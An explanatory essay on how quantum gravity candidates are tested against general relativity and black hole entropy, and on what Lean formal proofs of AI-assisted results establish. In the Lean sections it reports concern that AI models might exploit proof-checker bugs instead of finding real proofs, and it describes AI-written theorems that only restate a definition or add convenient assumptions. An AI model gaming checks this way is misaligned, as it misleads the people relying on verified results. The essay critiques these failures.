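The terms left out are smaller by a factor of Φ/c² or v²/c². For Mercury that is only a few parts in 10⁸, but the effect builds up over many orbits. Mercury's orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, mostly because the other planets pull on it. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier found that their pull did not account for all of the turning, and he attributed the rest to an unseen planet. The unexplained part is 43 arcseconds per century. In general relativity, the ellipse turns by an extra 6πGM/(c²a(1 − e²)) in each orbit, where M is the Sun's mass, a is half the ellipse's long axis and e is its eccentricity. For Mercury that is 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ radians, which adds up to 43 arcseconds over the 415 orbits in a century.

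Einstein knew the unexplained precession of Mercury's orbit, about 43 arcseconds per century, before he derived it from general relativity in 1915. In 1913 he and Michele Besso had calculated it from an earlier version of the theory and got 18. The 1915 result is still convincing because Einstein had nothing left to adjust. His equations contain one constant that relates curvature to matter, and he had already fixed it by requiring them to reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity.

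### Smooth space from discrete pieces

A quantum theory of gravity should reduce to general relativity in a known limit, but physicists often can't show that it does. Oppenheim calls this the main open problem of loop quantum gravity, the best-developed attempt to quantise Einstein's theory directly. In loop quantum gravity, a surface's area comes from the lines of a network that cross it. Each line has a label j (½, 1, 3/2 and so on) and contributes 8πγ√(j(j + 1)) Planck areas, where γ is a constant the theory doesn't fix. With the value of γ that most calculations use, the smallest contribution is about 10⁻⁶⁹ m², so the area of a sheet of paper might consist of more than 10⁶⁷ pieces.

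Crowther (2017), in *Inter-theory Relations in Quantum Gravity*, distinguishes two requirements for such a network to look like ordinary space. Huge numbers of pieces must together behave like something smooth, and a superposition of many geometries must look like a single geometry. Taking limits helps only with the smoothness. The superposition raises the question of why measurements have definite results, which physicists haven't settled for ordinary matter either.

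*Nonlocal correlations for semiclassical states in loop quantum gravity* (2025) reports that the theory's simple models of the expanding universe and of black holes reduce to general relativity at low energies, but that whether the theory does so for generic spacetimes is still an open question. The simple models assume a high degree of symmetry, which leaves only a few quantities to quantise.

For the general case, theorists use spinfoams, which assign an amplitude to each possible history of the network. The calculations build spacetime from small flat blocks, the four-dimensional counterparts of triangles. Tullio Regge had worked out in 1961 how to do general relativity with such blocks. Although each block is flat, there can be curvature where they meet. Six equilateral triangles around a point lie flat on a table, for example, but five leave a gap of 60 degrees and form a shallow cone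 when someone glues the gap shut. In four dimensions the blocks meet around triangles. Each triangle f has an area A_f and a gap ε_f, and Regge's equations come from the sum

S = Σ A_f ε_f.

A geometry satisfies the equations if small changes to it leave S the same. (The gaps change too, but their effects on S cancel.) Regge varied the lengths of the edges. Lengthening one edge changes the areas of several triangles at once, so their gaps only have to balance:

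Σ (∂A_f/∂ℓ) ε_f = 0 for every edge length ℓ.

Curved geometries can satisfy this. But in a spinfoam, the basic variables are the areas. If each area can change independently, S stays the same only if every gap is zero. Spacetime would then always be flat, and there would be no gravity. Specialists call this the flatness problem.

Bruno, Donà and Sreeram (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, found an extra condition that brings back Regge's equations. It requires the areas to match the shapes that the model's other variables give the blocks' faces. They proved that, with this condition and for a fixed set of blocks, the most-studied spinfoam model becomes equivalent to Regge's theory in the classical limit. The result is useful for showing what the model lacks, but it is much weaker as evidence for the amended model because they chose the condition to get the known answer.

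Other theorists suspect that the flatness is an artefact. The argument for it takes the classical limit on a fixed set of blocks and leaves making the blocks smaller until afterwards, but the order of two limits can change the result. For example, the fraction m/(m + n) goes to one if m grows without limit first, and to zero if n does. *Les Houches lectures on Spinfoam Path Integrals* (2026) suggests that the flatness might disappear if theorists refined the blocks first, and *Emergent Lorentzian Geometries from Spin-Foams and Group Field Theories* (2025) reports a similar argument. The original argument also considered only real solutions. Bruno and colleagues recount that later calculations with complex solutions found contributions from slightly curved geometries, within a range that narrows as the areas grow and widens as γ shrinks. Theorists still don't know how the full model behaves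 as the blocks become finer. Steven Carlip's *Black Hole Thermodynamics* (2014) noted that nobody had managed to calculate even the attraction between two masses in loop quantum gravity.

String theory does better at recovering general relativity. A string moves consistently only through a background spacetime that satisfies certain equations, and at large distances these become Einstein's. But they are Einstein's equations in ten dimensions with some extra fields, and theorists still have to explain why we don't observe six of the dimensions. A complete theory should also recover the quantum field theories of particle physics. Crowther observes that people have emphasized this requirement much less outside string theory.

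### An entropy that nobody has measured

The entropy of black holes, which theorists also expect a quantum theory of gravity to reproduce, follows from Hawking's temperature for a hole of mass M, T = ħc³/(8πGMk_B), where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. Adding a little mass dM adds energy c²dM, which raises the entropy by c²dM/T. Building up the whole hole in this way gives

S = 4πGk_B M²/(ħc) = k_B c³A/(4Għ),

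where A is the area of the horizon. In units of k_B, the entropy is a quarter of the area in Planck areas. A black hole as heavy as the Sun has a radius of 2.95 km and an area of 1.1 × 10⁸ m², so its entropy is about 10⁷⁷ k_B. That is roughly 10¹⁹ times the entropy of the Sun itself.

For ordinary matter, entropy is k_B times the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that look the same from outside. But in general relativity a black hole has no parts to arrange, and its mass, charge and spin describe it completely. If the entropy counts anything, it presumably counts quantum states of gravity. Carlip, in *Black Hole Entropy and the Problem of Universality*, calls black hole thermodynamics perhaps "the nearest thing we have to an 'experimental' result" in the field. Oppenheim includes both the state count and the classical limit in a short list of quick checks for new proposals.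 (The November 2026 paper written with GPT-6 Astra claims a classical limit and a calculation of the entropy.)

The first successful count in string theory came in 1996, from Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa, in *Microscopic Origin of the Bekenstein-Hawking Entropy*. They chose a very special black hole. It lives in five dimensions, in a supersymmetric theory, and carries as much charge as its mass allows. Its charges come down to two whole numbers, n and N. The area of its horizon gives an entropy, in units of k_B, of

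S = 2π√(nN).

To count the states, they imagined turning down the strength of gravity until there was no black hole any more. What remains is a set of D-branes, surfaces on which strings can end, wrapped around the small extra dimensions and carrying the same charges. The states are the ways to distribute n units of momentum among waves that run around a circle on these branes. The variety of the waves enters through a number c, which is 6(N + 1) here. A general formula by John Cardy says that for large n there are about exp(2π√(cn/6)) ways, so the entropy is

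S = 2π√(n(N + 1)).

If n is a million and N is ten thousand, the two formulas give 628,319 and 628,350. Both are approximations for large charges, so a difference of this size doesn't matter. The factor of a quarter in the entropy formula comes out right without any adjustment.

The weak point is the step in which gravity is turned down. *Emergence and Correspondence for String Theory Black Holes* (2019) stresses that the two entropies belong to different regimes. Strominger and Vafa counted the states in a regime where there is no black hole, and calculated the area in a regime where the simple picture of branes fails. In general, the number of states could change in between. Strominger and Vafa dealt with this by counting some states as +1 and others as −1. In a supersymmetric theory, states of this kind can appear or disappear only in pairs that cancel, so the total is the same at any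 strength of gravity.

Real black holes don't have this protection. Physicists soon extended the calculation to many other black holes with nearly the maximum charge, but Carlip notes that the factor of a quarter becomes harder to get far from the maximum. In 2012 string theorists still had no such count for an ordinary uncharged black hole.

### Where the candidates disagree

Since everyone aims for the same quarter of the area, Ashoke Sen and others turned to the next term. In Planck units, with k_B = 1, the entropy of a large black hole of size a is

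S = A/4 + C ln a + …

The coefficient C depends only on massless particles and on distances far above the Planck length, so theorists can calculate it from general relativity and quantum field theory without knowing the deeper theory. They can then compare it with that theory's count of states. *Logarithmic corrections to the entropy of near-extremal rotating black holes* (2026) describes this as a much sharper test than the area alone. When Sen summarised the results in *Logarithmic Corrections to Schwarzschild and Other Non-extremal Black Hole Entropy* (2012), string theory had passed the test in every case where both numbers were available. In the version with the most supersymmetry, both methods give C = −8. Anupam, Athira and colleagues later confirmed the gravitational side of the comparison by a different method in *Logarithmic Correction to BPS Black Hole Entropy from Supersymmetric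 Index* (2023).

Loop quantum gravity did not pass this test. For an ordinary non-rotating black hole in a world with only gravity, Sen obtained C = 212/45 − 3, or about 1.7, while the published counts in loop quantum gravity imply −2. For a black hole as heavy as the Sun, ln a is about 88, so the corrections to the entropy, C ln a, are roughly +150 and −180. That is a difference of about 330 in an entropy of 10⁷⁷, on which the two calculations otherwise agree.

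No experiment will settle the corrections to the Bekenstein-Hawking entropy formula. *Can BBH Merger GW Data Constrain Corrections to Bekenstein-Hawking Entropy?* (2024) tries to limit them using gravitational waves from merging black holes. But the waves only provide measurements of the horizons' areas, with errors of at least a few percent, and physicists have to assume a formula to convert area into entropy.

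The mismatch is still a serious problem for loop quantum gravity, because any theory that has general relativity as its limit should agree with Sen's coefficient. Sen says the loop calculations seem to lack the contribution from massless gravitons, possibly because of the difficulty with the classical limit. If so, the two failures have the same cause. The definition of entropy also affects C, which changes by one if states are counted per unit of mass instead of per unit of area. *Gibbs' paradox and black-hole entropy* (2007) repeats a warning that the corrections mean little until the entropy is carefully defined, but Sen's comparison already allows for this.

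### Why so many theories get the same number

Reproducing the area formula hardly distinguishes the candidate theories. Carlip's *Effective Conformal Descriptions of Black Hole Entropy* (2012) lists three methods from string theory, three from loop quantum gravity and several others that all reproduce it. Some count the states of branes, some count the places where a network crosses the horizon, and some measure the entanglement between the inside and the outside. A few of these methods may describe the same states in different ways, but they can't all be right about what a black hole is made of.

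Part of the explanation is selection. Carlip's *Black Hole Thermodynamics and Statistical Mechanics* (2008) says that there were "undoubtedly" calculations that gave the wrong entropy and went unpublished. Carlip doesn't think selection is the full explanation, because it doesn't explain why any of the methods work. He suspects that a symmetry does. Very close to the horizon, physics looks approximately two-dimensional and has no preferred scale, and Cardy's formula then gives the number of states whatever the states are. Carlip described this idea as work in progress. If he is right, the entropy follows largely from how general relativity behaves near a horizon, and a theory that already recovers general relativity deserves little extra credit for getting the entropy right.

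Loop quantum gravity also has an adjustable constant. Its standard count gives

S = (0.2375/γ) × A/4,

which is correct only if γ is 0.2375. Theorists choose that value for this reason. Einstein also fixed a constant by matching an older result, but he could then calculate Mercury's orbit and compare it with a measurement. With γ fixed, loop quantum gravity gives the right entropy for rotating, charged and distorted black holes too, as Carlip points out. This is worth something, though perhaps not as much as it seems, since the count depends on little besides the area. A different way of counting the states needs a different γ. Some tentative spinfoam results also suggest that γ has to shrink as the blocks become finer, and it's unclear how that fits with a value of 0.2375.

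### What a match can establish

Crowther distinguishes constraints, which a theory must satisfy before anyone should accept it, from features that only make it more credible. Recovering general relativity is a constraint, because a theory that demonstrably fails to do so gets the motion of planets wrong, however elegant it may be at the Planck scale. A theory that recovers general relativity keeps its successes and can explain them.

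Physicists derive a few important equations or numbers of general relativity from the new theory and infer the rest, rather than deriving every result again. Crowther calls this a "shortcut to results". Success is hard to establish this way because there is no fixed rule for when experts should be convinced. For quantum gravity, she expects a full demonstration only once somebody has a nearly complete theory.

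A theory that starts from general relativity may also fail to reproduce it. Loop quantum gravity and causal set theory, which treats spacetime as a collection of separate events ordered by cause and effect, both include structures that correspond to spacetimes. But they also allow a great many that resemble no spacetime, and their supporters are still looking for laws that select the right ones.

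Even if a theory recovered all of known physics, its new claims would remain untested. According to Crowther, many microscopic theories can produce the same spacetime at large distances, much as fluids made of different molecules can flow in the same way. This helps to explain why general relativity works so well even though nobody knows the microscopic theory underlying it. It also means that recovering general relativity shows only that a theory is one of the many that could produce it.

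Philosophers disagree about how much a match supports a theory when the theorist knew the answer beforehand. Some object to using the same result both to build a theory and to support it. Crowther thinks that satisfying a constraint is evidence whether or not the constraint was used to build the theory, though she allows that surprise might add some weight. Her view seems right when a requirement is hard to meet together with all the others, but it seems wrong for a constant like γ, because a theory that could have matched any entropy gains no support from matching this one.

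Most cases are somewhere in between. Strominger and Vafa had no constant to tune, but they chose their target. *Conceptual Analysis of Black Hole Entropy in String Theory* (2019) describes how they looked for a black hole to which Vafa's methods would apply, and how Strominger worked out its entropy from gravity. Saha, Sen and Shanmugapriya (2026), in *Logarithm of charge ratio in black hole entropy*, reproduced a finer correction, which depends on the ratio of a black hole's electric and magnetic charges. They had to choose the right shortest distance for the calculation, variable for one of the fields, weighting of field configurations and statistical ensemble. They give physical reasons for these choices and checked the weighting separately against string field theory. Still, they knew the answers from the microscopic counts, and a theorist whose result disagrees with a known answer will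 normally look harder for a mistake than one whose result agrees. Oriti (2017), in *No alternative to proliferation*, considers all non-empirical criteria weaker than data, partly because bias affects them more easily. Software that can try thousands of variants until one passes makes this bias worse.

Saha and colleagues also calculated the correction for a class of theories with less supersymmetry, for which nobody has yet counted the states. If someone counts them and gets the same result, that will be better evidence than another match with an already known number.

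## What a formal proof settles

Consistency checks and known limits depend on long calculations, in which people and machines both make mistakes. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of an argument against the axioms of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Leo de Moura introduced it in 2013.

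### How Lean checks a proof

Everything in Lean has a type. The number 3, for example, has the type of natural numbers, and a mass m has the type of real numbers. A statement such as 0 < m is also a type, and its proofs are the objects of that type. To check a proof, Lean only has to check that it has the right type, which is mechanical.

Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026), in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, illustrate this with the kinetic energy of a particle that moves along a line. They first define a particle:

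```
structure Particle where
  mass : ℝ
  velocity : ℝ
  mass_pos : 0 < mass
```

The last line is an assumption. Nobody can create a particle in this model without supplying a proof that its mass is positive. Next they define the kinetic energy of a particle p as

```
1 / 2 * p.mass * p.velocity ^ 2
```

and state that it is never negative:

```
theorem kineticEnergy_nonneg (p : Particle) : 0 ≤ kineticEnergy p
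```

The proof takes three commands, which Lean users call tactics. The first replaces the name of the kinetic energy with its formula, so the goal becomes 0 ≤ ½mv². The second brings in the assumption that the mass is positive. The third applies a general rule about products to show that ½mv² is not negative, since ½ and m are positive and v² is not negative. The proof would fail without the assumption about the mass, because a mass of −2 and a velocity of 1 would give a kinetic energy of −1.

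Lean builds a complete proof from the tactics and passes it to the kernel, the small part of the program that checks proofs. The kernel checks the whole proof, whether a person or an AI found it. Once the proof passes, later proofs can use the theorem as a single step. Mathlib, Lean's main library, contains nearly 300,000 theorems.

Until recently, formalizing a proof was slow. By Hales's figures, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took some 20 years of human work. In 2026 Anthropic's AI formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

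### Three questions about a checked proof

Krippendorf and colleagues ask three questions about any formal proof in physics. The first is whether the proof establishes the formal statement, which the proof assistant Lean can check. The other two, which Lean can't check, are whether that statement expresses the intended physics and whether the assumptions are right for the system it describes.

In the kinetic-energy example, Lean would accept the same theorem with the same proof even if someone had forgotten the factor of ½ or typed v⁴ instead of v², because the result would still never be negative. The formula can also be what the author intended and still be wrong for the system. A proton in the Large Hadron Collider has a kinetic energy of about 7,000 GeV, but ½mv² gives less than 0.5 GeV for a proton at any speed below that of light.

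The second question comes up in pure mathematics too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a statement and would reject only an attempted proof of it.

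A formal proof can also be correct but prove less than its readers think. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its models, about 290 of them with Lean code. In around 38 of those, according to Xena, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said otherwise, but a reader who sees Lean code with a paper can easily assume that a computer has checked the main result.

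### The Riemann hypothesis in one day

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum that defines the Riemann zeta function converges when the real part of s is greater than one, and mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to every other complex number except s = 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½. If he was right, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be.

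On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. He posted a four-page note and the Lean code, but no paper (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The code is 17 million lines long and would take about 19 months to read at one line a second for eight hours a day.

The proof's correctness was nevertheless certain within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published on 21 November, certifies that both the statement and the proof are correct. The statement was easier to check because it was already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it more than a year earlier, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit the proof. It fits on one line: if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and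 s is not 1, then the real part of s is ½. (The "+ 1" is there because n can be zero.) An expert can see that this line is right without knowing anything about the other 17 million lines.

Computers did the remaining checks. Andrew Sutherland of MIT recorded his results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 files compiled without errors on the day of the announcement. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, which belong to ordinary mathematics, so it contained no hidden assumptions. Two separate programs confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files is the one in Mathlib. Dozens of other people compiled the code and got the same result.

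The kernel itself was one possible weakness. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, recounts in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers that year. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof, although Breitner has not seen one do so unless someone asked it to. The standard protection is to run several independently written checkers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner had also just written a checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof that it can never accept a false proof. It checked the whole Riemann proof in just over three minutes.

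Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the main checks and reported the results in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a shorter version, of 76,000 lines, and six kernels accepted it the next day. Explaining the proof takes longer than checking it. Rubinstein's account, a 265-page draft he wrote with AI's help, still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Mathematicians therefore knew that the Riemann hypothesis is true before most of them understood why.

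Nobody has to test the theorem by experiment, because the definition of the zeta function determines where its zeros are. Before the proof, people had computed trillions of zeros and found every one where Riemann expected it. That was good evidence, but a pattern in numbers may first fail at a very large number. A standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number is slightly too high for every large number anyone has tried. John Littlewood proved in 1914 that the estimate is sometimes too low, and the first such case is probably near 10³¹⁶.

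A formal proof can show what follows from a physical theory, but it cannot show that the theory is true. The physical world exists independently of anyone's definitions, so the theory's assumptions may not suit the system it describes. This problem doesn't arise for the Riemann hypothesis.

### A physics result that nobody can prove

Most results in theoretical physics have no rigorous proof to formalize. In *Axioms for physical reasoning* (2026), Michael Douglas, a physicist at Harvard, shows what a proof assistant can do in such a case. His example is a famous 1994 result by Nathan Seiberg and Edward Witten, who found the exact low-energy behaviour of a supersymmetric quantum field theory.

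In the simplest version, the forces have the symmetry group SU(2), like the weak force. One of the fields that supersymmetry adds can take various constant values in empty space at no cost in energy. The theory therefore has many possible vacuum states, which physicists label by a complex number u. In almost every one of them, the physics at low energies looks like electromagnetism. A complex number τ describes the strength of this electromagnetic force, and its imaginary part is large when the force is weak. Seiberg and Witten found τ for every u. The answer comes from the equation

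y² = (x² − u)² − Λ⁴,

where Λ is the energy at which the force becomes strong. For complex x and y, the solutions form a surface shaped like a doughnut, and τ measures the doughnut's proportions. The right-hand side is zero when x² = u + Λ² or x² = u − Λ², which usually gives four values of x. Two of them coincide only if u is Λ² or −Λ², and the doughnut is then pinched. In the first of these vacua a magnetic monopole, which is normally heavy, becomes massless. In the second it is a particle with both electric and magnetic charge.

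Physicists trust this solution as much as any result in the field, partly because Nikita Nekrasov later got the same answer by a very different method. But the original argument combines several physical principles and is not a proof. To prove the solution, somebody would first have to construct the quantum field theory rigorously, as OpenAI's models did for a related theory without supersymmetry.

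Instead of trying to prove the physical principles, Douglas wrote them down as physical postulates and used Lean to check what follows from them. There are eight, which for SU(2) amount roughly to this:

| Postulate | Content |
|---|---|
| H0 | At low energies there is one electromagnetic force, with whole-number electric and magnetic charges |
| H1 | A single complex function fixes both τ and the particle masses, and the imaginary part of τ is positive, which excludes negative probabilities |
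| H2 | The solution is singular exactly where a charged particle becomes massless |
| H3 | Taking u once around such a point relabels the charges, by a rule that depends on the massless particle's charge |
| H4 | Which charges count as electric and which as magnetic is a convention |
| H5 | An anomaly breaks a continuous symmetry and leaves a discrete one, which turns u into −u |
| H6 | Where the force is weak, the usual approximation holds, with corrections in powers of Λ⁴ |
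| H7 | Λ is the only energy scale, so changing its size only rescales the theory |

Douglas also wrote a dictionary between the mathematics and the physics. The purely mathematical axioms cannot use physical terms. In Lean, τ is a ratio of two integrals around the doughnut, and a separate dictionary entry identifies this ratio with the strength of the force. One of the theorems is that u dτ/du approaches i/π when u is large. The theorem is pure mathematics, but with the dictionary it means that the force gets weaker at high energies, at the rate physicists expect. Someone who doubts the physics can therefore dispute the dictionary or the postulates without disputing the proof.

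The main theorem is that some τ(u) satisfies the conditions and that it is unique, apart from the choice of which charges to call electric. The uniqueness proof uses λ, a function that mathematicians have known since the nineteenth century. The postulates imply

λ(τ(u)) = 2Λ²/(u + Λ²).

The right-hand side equals 1 at u = Λ², is infinite at u = −Λ², and approaches 0 as u grows. The solution is singular at these three places. Different values of τ can have the same λ, but only if a relabelling of the charges turns one into the other. So any two solutions agree up to such a relabelling.

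Douglas also derived what Seiberg and Witten had assumed, that there are exactly two vacua where a particle becomes massless. For curves of the usual algebraic form, H2 and H3 together with the behaviour at weak coupling allow 12ℓ − 10 such vacua, where ℓ is a positive whole number, so there could be 2, 14, 26 and so on. H7 excludes every number except 2.

### Finding out what a theorem assumes

Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. For the SU(2) results, the list contains Lean's three standard axioms and at most five classical facts, such as properties of λ, that Mathlib did not yet include. It contains no physics because Douglas made the postulates hypotheses of the theorems. Each theorem therefore has the form "if a theory satisfies these conditions, then it has this solution." To find everything a result assumes, a reader has to check both the list and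 the theorem's statement.

Douglas could also have declared the postulates as axioms, but Krippendorf and colleagues advise against this. An axiom applies to everything built on it, and if two axioms contradict each other, Lean will accept a proof of anything, including 0 = 1. If hypotheses contradict each other, only the theorems that use them become worthless.

The printed list also makes a result's weak points easy to see. For the larger groups SU(N), Douglas's main theorems depend on one big axiom that already contains much of what they are supposed to prove. He describes this part as a skeleton for future work. In the SU(2) case, by contrast, none of the five classical facts resembles the conclusion.

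Douglas tested the mathematics with a numerical program that shares no code with the Lean files. It ran 278 checks, to 30 or 40 digits. One of the five facts, for instance, is that three functions of τ satisfy θ₃⁴ = θ₂⁴ + θ₄⁴. At τ = i, the value that belongs to u = 3Λ², the left side is about 1.3932 and each term on the right is about 0.6966. The program also helped find the formula for λ by integrating around the doughnut and comparing the result with six candidates.

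Numerical tests can find a wrong number but not a missing condition. One proposed set of axioms passed 62 checks at 40 digits, but an AI model looking for faults still found three gaps. AI models also did much of the other reviewing. Douglas wrote the formalization with a lot of help from Claude and checked it with Gemini and OpenAI's Codex. People who know the physics can repeat this review because they only have to read eight postulates and a dictionary. But neither these reviewers nor the numerical program can show that the theory describes nature, and physicists have found no sign of supersymmetry.

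### Hallucinated assumptions

Douglas wants all this bookkeeping because he thinks the typical error of AI systems in physics is a hallucinated assumption, meaning an unphysical premise or a skipped subtlety presented as if it had been derived. He says wrong algebra is easy to catch automatically.

He gives no counts, but Hsu's paper with GPT-5 fits the description well. To formalize it, someone would have had to define compatibility with relativity and then prove that GPT-5's condition captures it, and the attempt would have stalled there. AI systems also still make ordinary slips. OpenAI retracted three of its 722 mathematics papers because of a sign error. None of the three came with Lean code, which supports Douglas's view that a computer can catch this kind of mistake.

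Lean forces people to state their assumptions but cannot stop them from making bad ones. Douglas found that the stated assumptions often did not mean what he intended. For example, the first version of H3 was true of every theory, because it required only that a rule for relabelling charges exist, not that the solution obey it.

H6 had a similar problem, which took longer to find. It says that the function behind the solution, F, is the usual approximation F₀ plus corrections:

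F = F₀ + c₁Λ⁴ + c₂Λ⁸ + …

Here c₁, c₂ and so on may depend on the fields but not on Λ. However, H6 concerns a single value of Λ, so any F satisfies the equation if c₁ = (F − F₀)/Λ⁴ and the other coefficients are zero. Douglas repaired the postulate by also requiring each coefficient to change in a fixed way when all the fields are rescaled. For every "there exists" in an assumption, he now asks whether someone could construct the object by working backwards from the answer.

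An assumption that is too strong can be just as bad. According to physics textbooks, a symmetry of order 2N acts on the vacua, so for SU(2) one would have to apply it four times to get back to the start. Douglas put this into H5 and discovered that it is false when he tried to prove that the actual solution satisfies H5. The symmetry acts that way on the underlying field, but u depends on the square of the field, so the symmetry turns u into −u and applying it twice restores u. With the original H5, no theory could have met all the conditions. A uniqueness theorem would have been true only because it applied to nothing, and Lean would still have accepted it.

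### Errors in published physics

Formalization has also revealed a mistake in a well-known physics paper. The Standard Model has one Higgs field, and a popular extension has two. In the extension, a function called the potential gives the energy of empty space for any values of the two fields. If the potential has no lower limit, the theory has no state of lowest energy and makes no sense. In 2006 Markos Maniatis and three colleagues published a condition that was supposed to hold exactly when the potential has a lower limit. *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (Tooby-Smith, 2026) proved that some potentials satisfy the condition but have no lower limit.

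A simplified potential shows how this can happen. Let a and b be the values of the two fields, and let the potential be

V = b⁴ − ab.

V has a lower limit in every direction, because b⁴ eventually outgrows ab when both fields grow in a fixed proportion, and V stays at zero when b is zero. But if b stays at 1 while a grows, V = 1 − a, which has no lower limit. The 2006 condition in effect tests each direction separately, whereas a stable theory needs one limit that works for all directions. These two requirements are easy to confuse on paper, but they are different statements in Lean.

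The error does little damage, because it affects only potentials on the border between stable and unstable, and many physicists use a simpler test that it does not affect. Tooby-Smith is more worried about what it implies for other papers. He had picked this one as a routine exercise because he expected it to be correct, and it was among the first research papers in physics that anyone tried to formalize. A handful of papers is far too few to estimate an error rate. Still, the paper had been a standard reference for twenty years, and he found no sign that anyone had noticed the mistake.

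People found the gap in the proof of the generalized quantum Stein's lemma without Lean, although the lemma is sometimes mentioned as another success of this kind. The lemma concerns an experimenter who receives n copies of a quantum state and has to decide whether it is a particular state or one from a set of alternatives. The chance of mistaking an alternative for the particular state shrinks roughly as e^(−nR), and the lemma gives R. Researchers published a proof in 2010, others found the gap in 2023, and a corrected proof followed in 2024. Meiburg, Lessa and Soldati (2025), in *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean*, then formalized the corrected proof and fixed some minor imprecisions. At that point they still assumed a few standard facts of quantum theory, which Lean allows through the keyword `sorry`, used to mark a missing proof.

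### Theorems that only repeat a definition

Krippendorf and colleagues warn about a failure that is common in code written by AI. A theorem has a name that sounds like a physical law, but its proof only unfolds a definition that already contains the law. Someone could define the entropy of a black hole in Lean as a quarter of its horizon area and then prove a theorem called `entropy_eq_quarter_area`. Lean would accept it, and `#print axioms` would show nothing unusual. A real result would define the entropy by counting quantum states, define the area separately, and prove that the two agree. (The November 2026 paper on quantum gravity came without a formal proof, so physicists have to check by hand whether its entropy calculation does this.)

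AI systems also tend to define a narrower object than intended, or to add assumptions that make a proof easier. These problems are hard to find in a large body of code that no person has read, and Krippendorf and colleagues think successful compilation makes people overconfident. They would like every important definition to come with theorems that would fail if the definition were wrong, much as programmers write tests for software. These theorems can check known special cases, symmetries or limits.

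For the kinetic energy, one such theorem is that doubling the velocity multiplies the energy by four. This would catch a formula with v⁴ but not one missing the ½. Another is that the energy grows at a rate equal to force times velocity, which only the formula with the ½ satisfies. For a theory of quantum gravity, the tests could be whether general relativity and the entropy formula follow from it. An AI can write such tests quickly, but a physicist still has to decide which ones the theory should pass.

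## What a checked proof leaves open, as the Yang–Mills review showed

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, the kind of quantum field theory that describes every known force except gravity. The proof came with a version written in Lean, so a computer could check each step. Five physicists then spent about a month checking whether the formal theorem matched the one OpenAI had announced, and at first it didn't quite match.

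### What it means for a field theory to exist

Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down the classical version of the theory in 1954, as a generalisation of electromagnetism. Photons carry no electric charge, so two beams of light pass through each other. The force particles of Yang–Mills theory usually carry the charge they respond to, so they act on one another. For the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together, physicists call these particles gluons.

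Physicists have used the quantum version of Yang–Mills theory for about fifty years. Chatterjee remarks in *Yang–Mills for mathematicians* that they get surprisingly accurate predictions "without really understanding what these objects are". A mathematician wants a space of possible states, a rule for how each state looks to an observer who has moved, turned or sped up, and a list of the quantities measurable in each region of spacetime. The theory exists if somebody can define all of these exactly and prove that they satisfy the usual axioms.

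The standard construction starts from a grid that Kenneth Wilson proposed in 1974. Each link between neighbouring points carries a matrix from the theory's symmetry group, which is SU(3) for the strong force. Multiplying the four matrices around a small square p gives a matrix U_p. It is the identity matrix if there is no field there, and it moves away from the identity as the field gets stronger. Every arrangement of matrices on the grid gets the weight

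exp[(2/g²) Σ Re tr U_p],

where g is the strength of the force, Re tr is the real part of the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and Σ runs over all the squares. (The grid treats time as a fourth direction of space. A theorem from the 1970s gives conditions for recovering ordinary time at the end.)

The spacing a then has to go to zero, and g has to change with it. David Gross and Frank Wilczek, and independently David Politzer, discovered in 1973 that the strong force gets weaker at short distances. For gluons alone, the rule is approximately

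g² = 8π²/(11 ln(1/(aΛ))),

where Λ is a fixed energy and the units make ħ and c equal to one. If the spacing is a tenth of 1/Λ, g² is about 3.1. If it is a millionth, g² is about 0.5. Tadeusz Bałaban got part of the way to the limit in the 1980s by proving that the sums over all arrangements stay under control in a box of fixed size. His papers run to hundreds of pages, and few people have worked through them.

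### The half of the problem that stayed open

Existence is only the first half of a problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, Jaffe and Witten's official description of the problem, also requires a proof that the theory has a mass gap, meaning that every state other than empty space has at least a fixed amount Δ more energy than empty space. OpenAI did not claim to have proved the mass gap, so DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) describes the announcement as half an answer.

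The gap is a quantum effect. Waves in the classical theory travel at the speed of light and can have arbitrarily little energy. But in computer simulations of a world containing only gluons, the lightest particle, a ball of gluons, has a mass of about 1.7 GeV. A gap also makes a force short-ranged. In this world, the influence of one place on another would fall by a factor of about 2.7 every 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ m.

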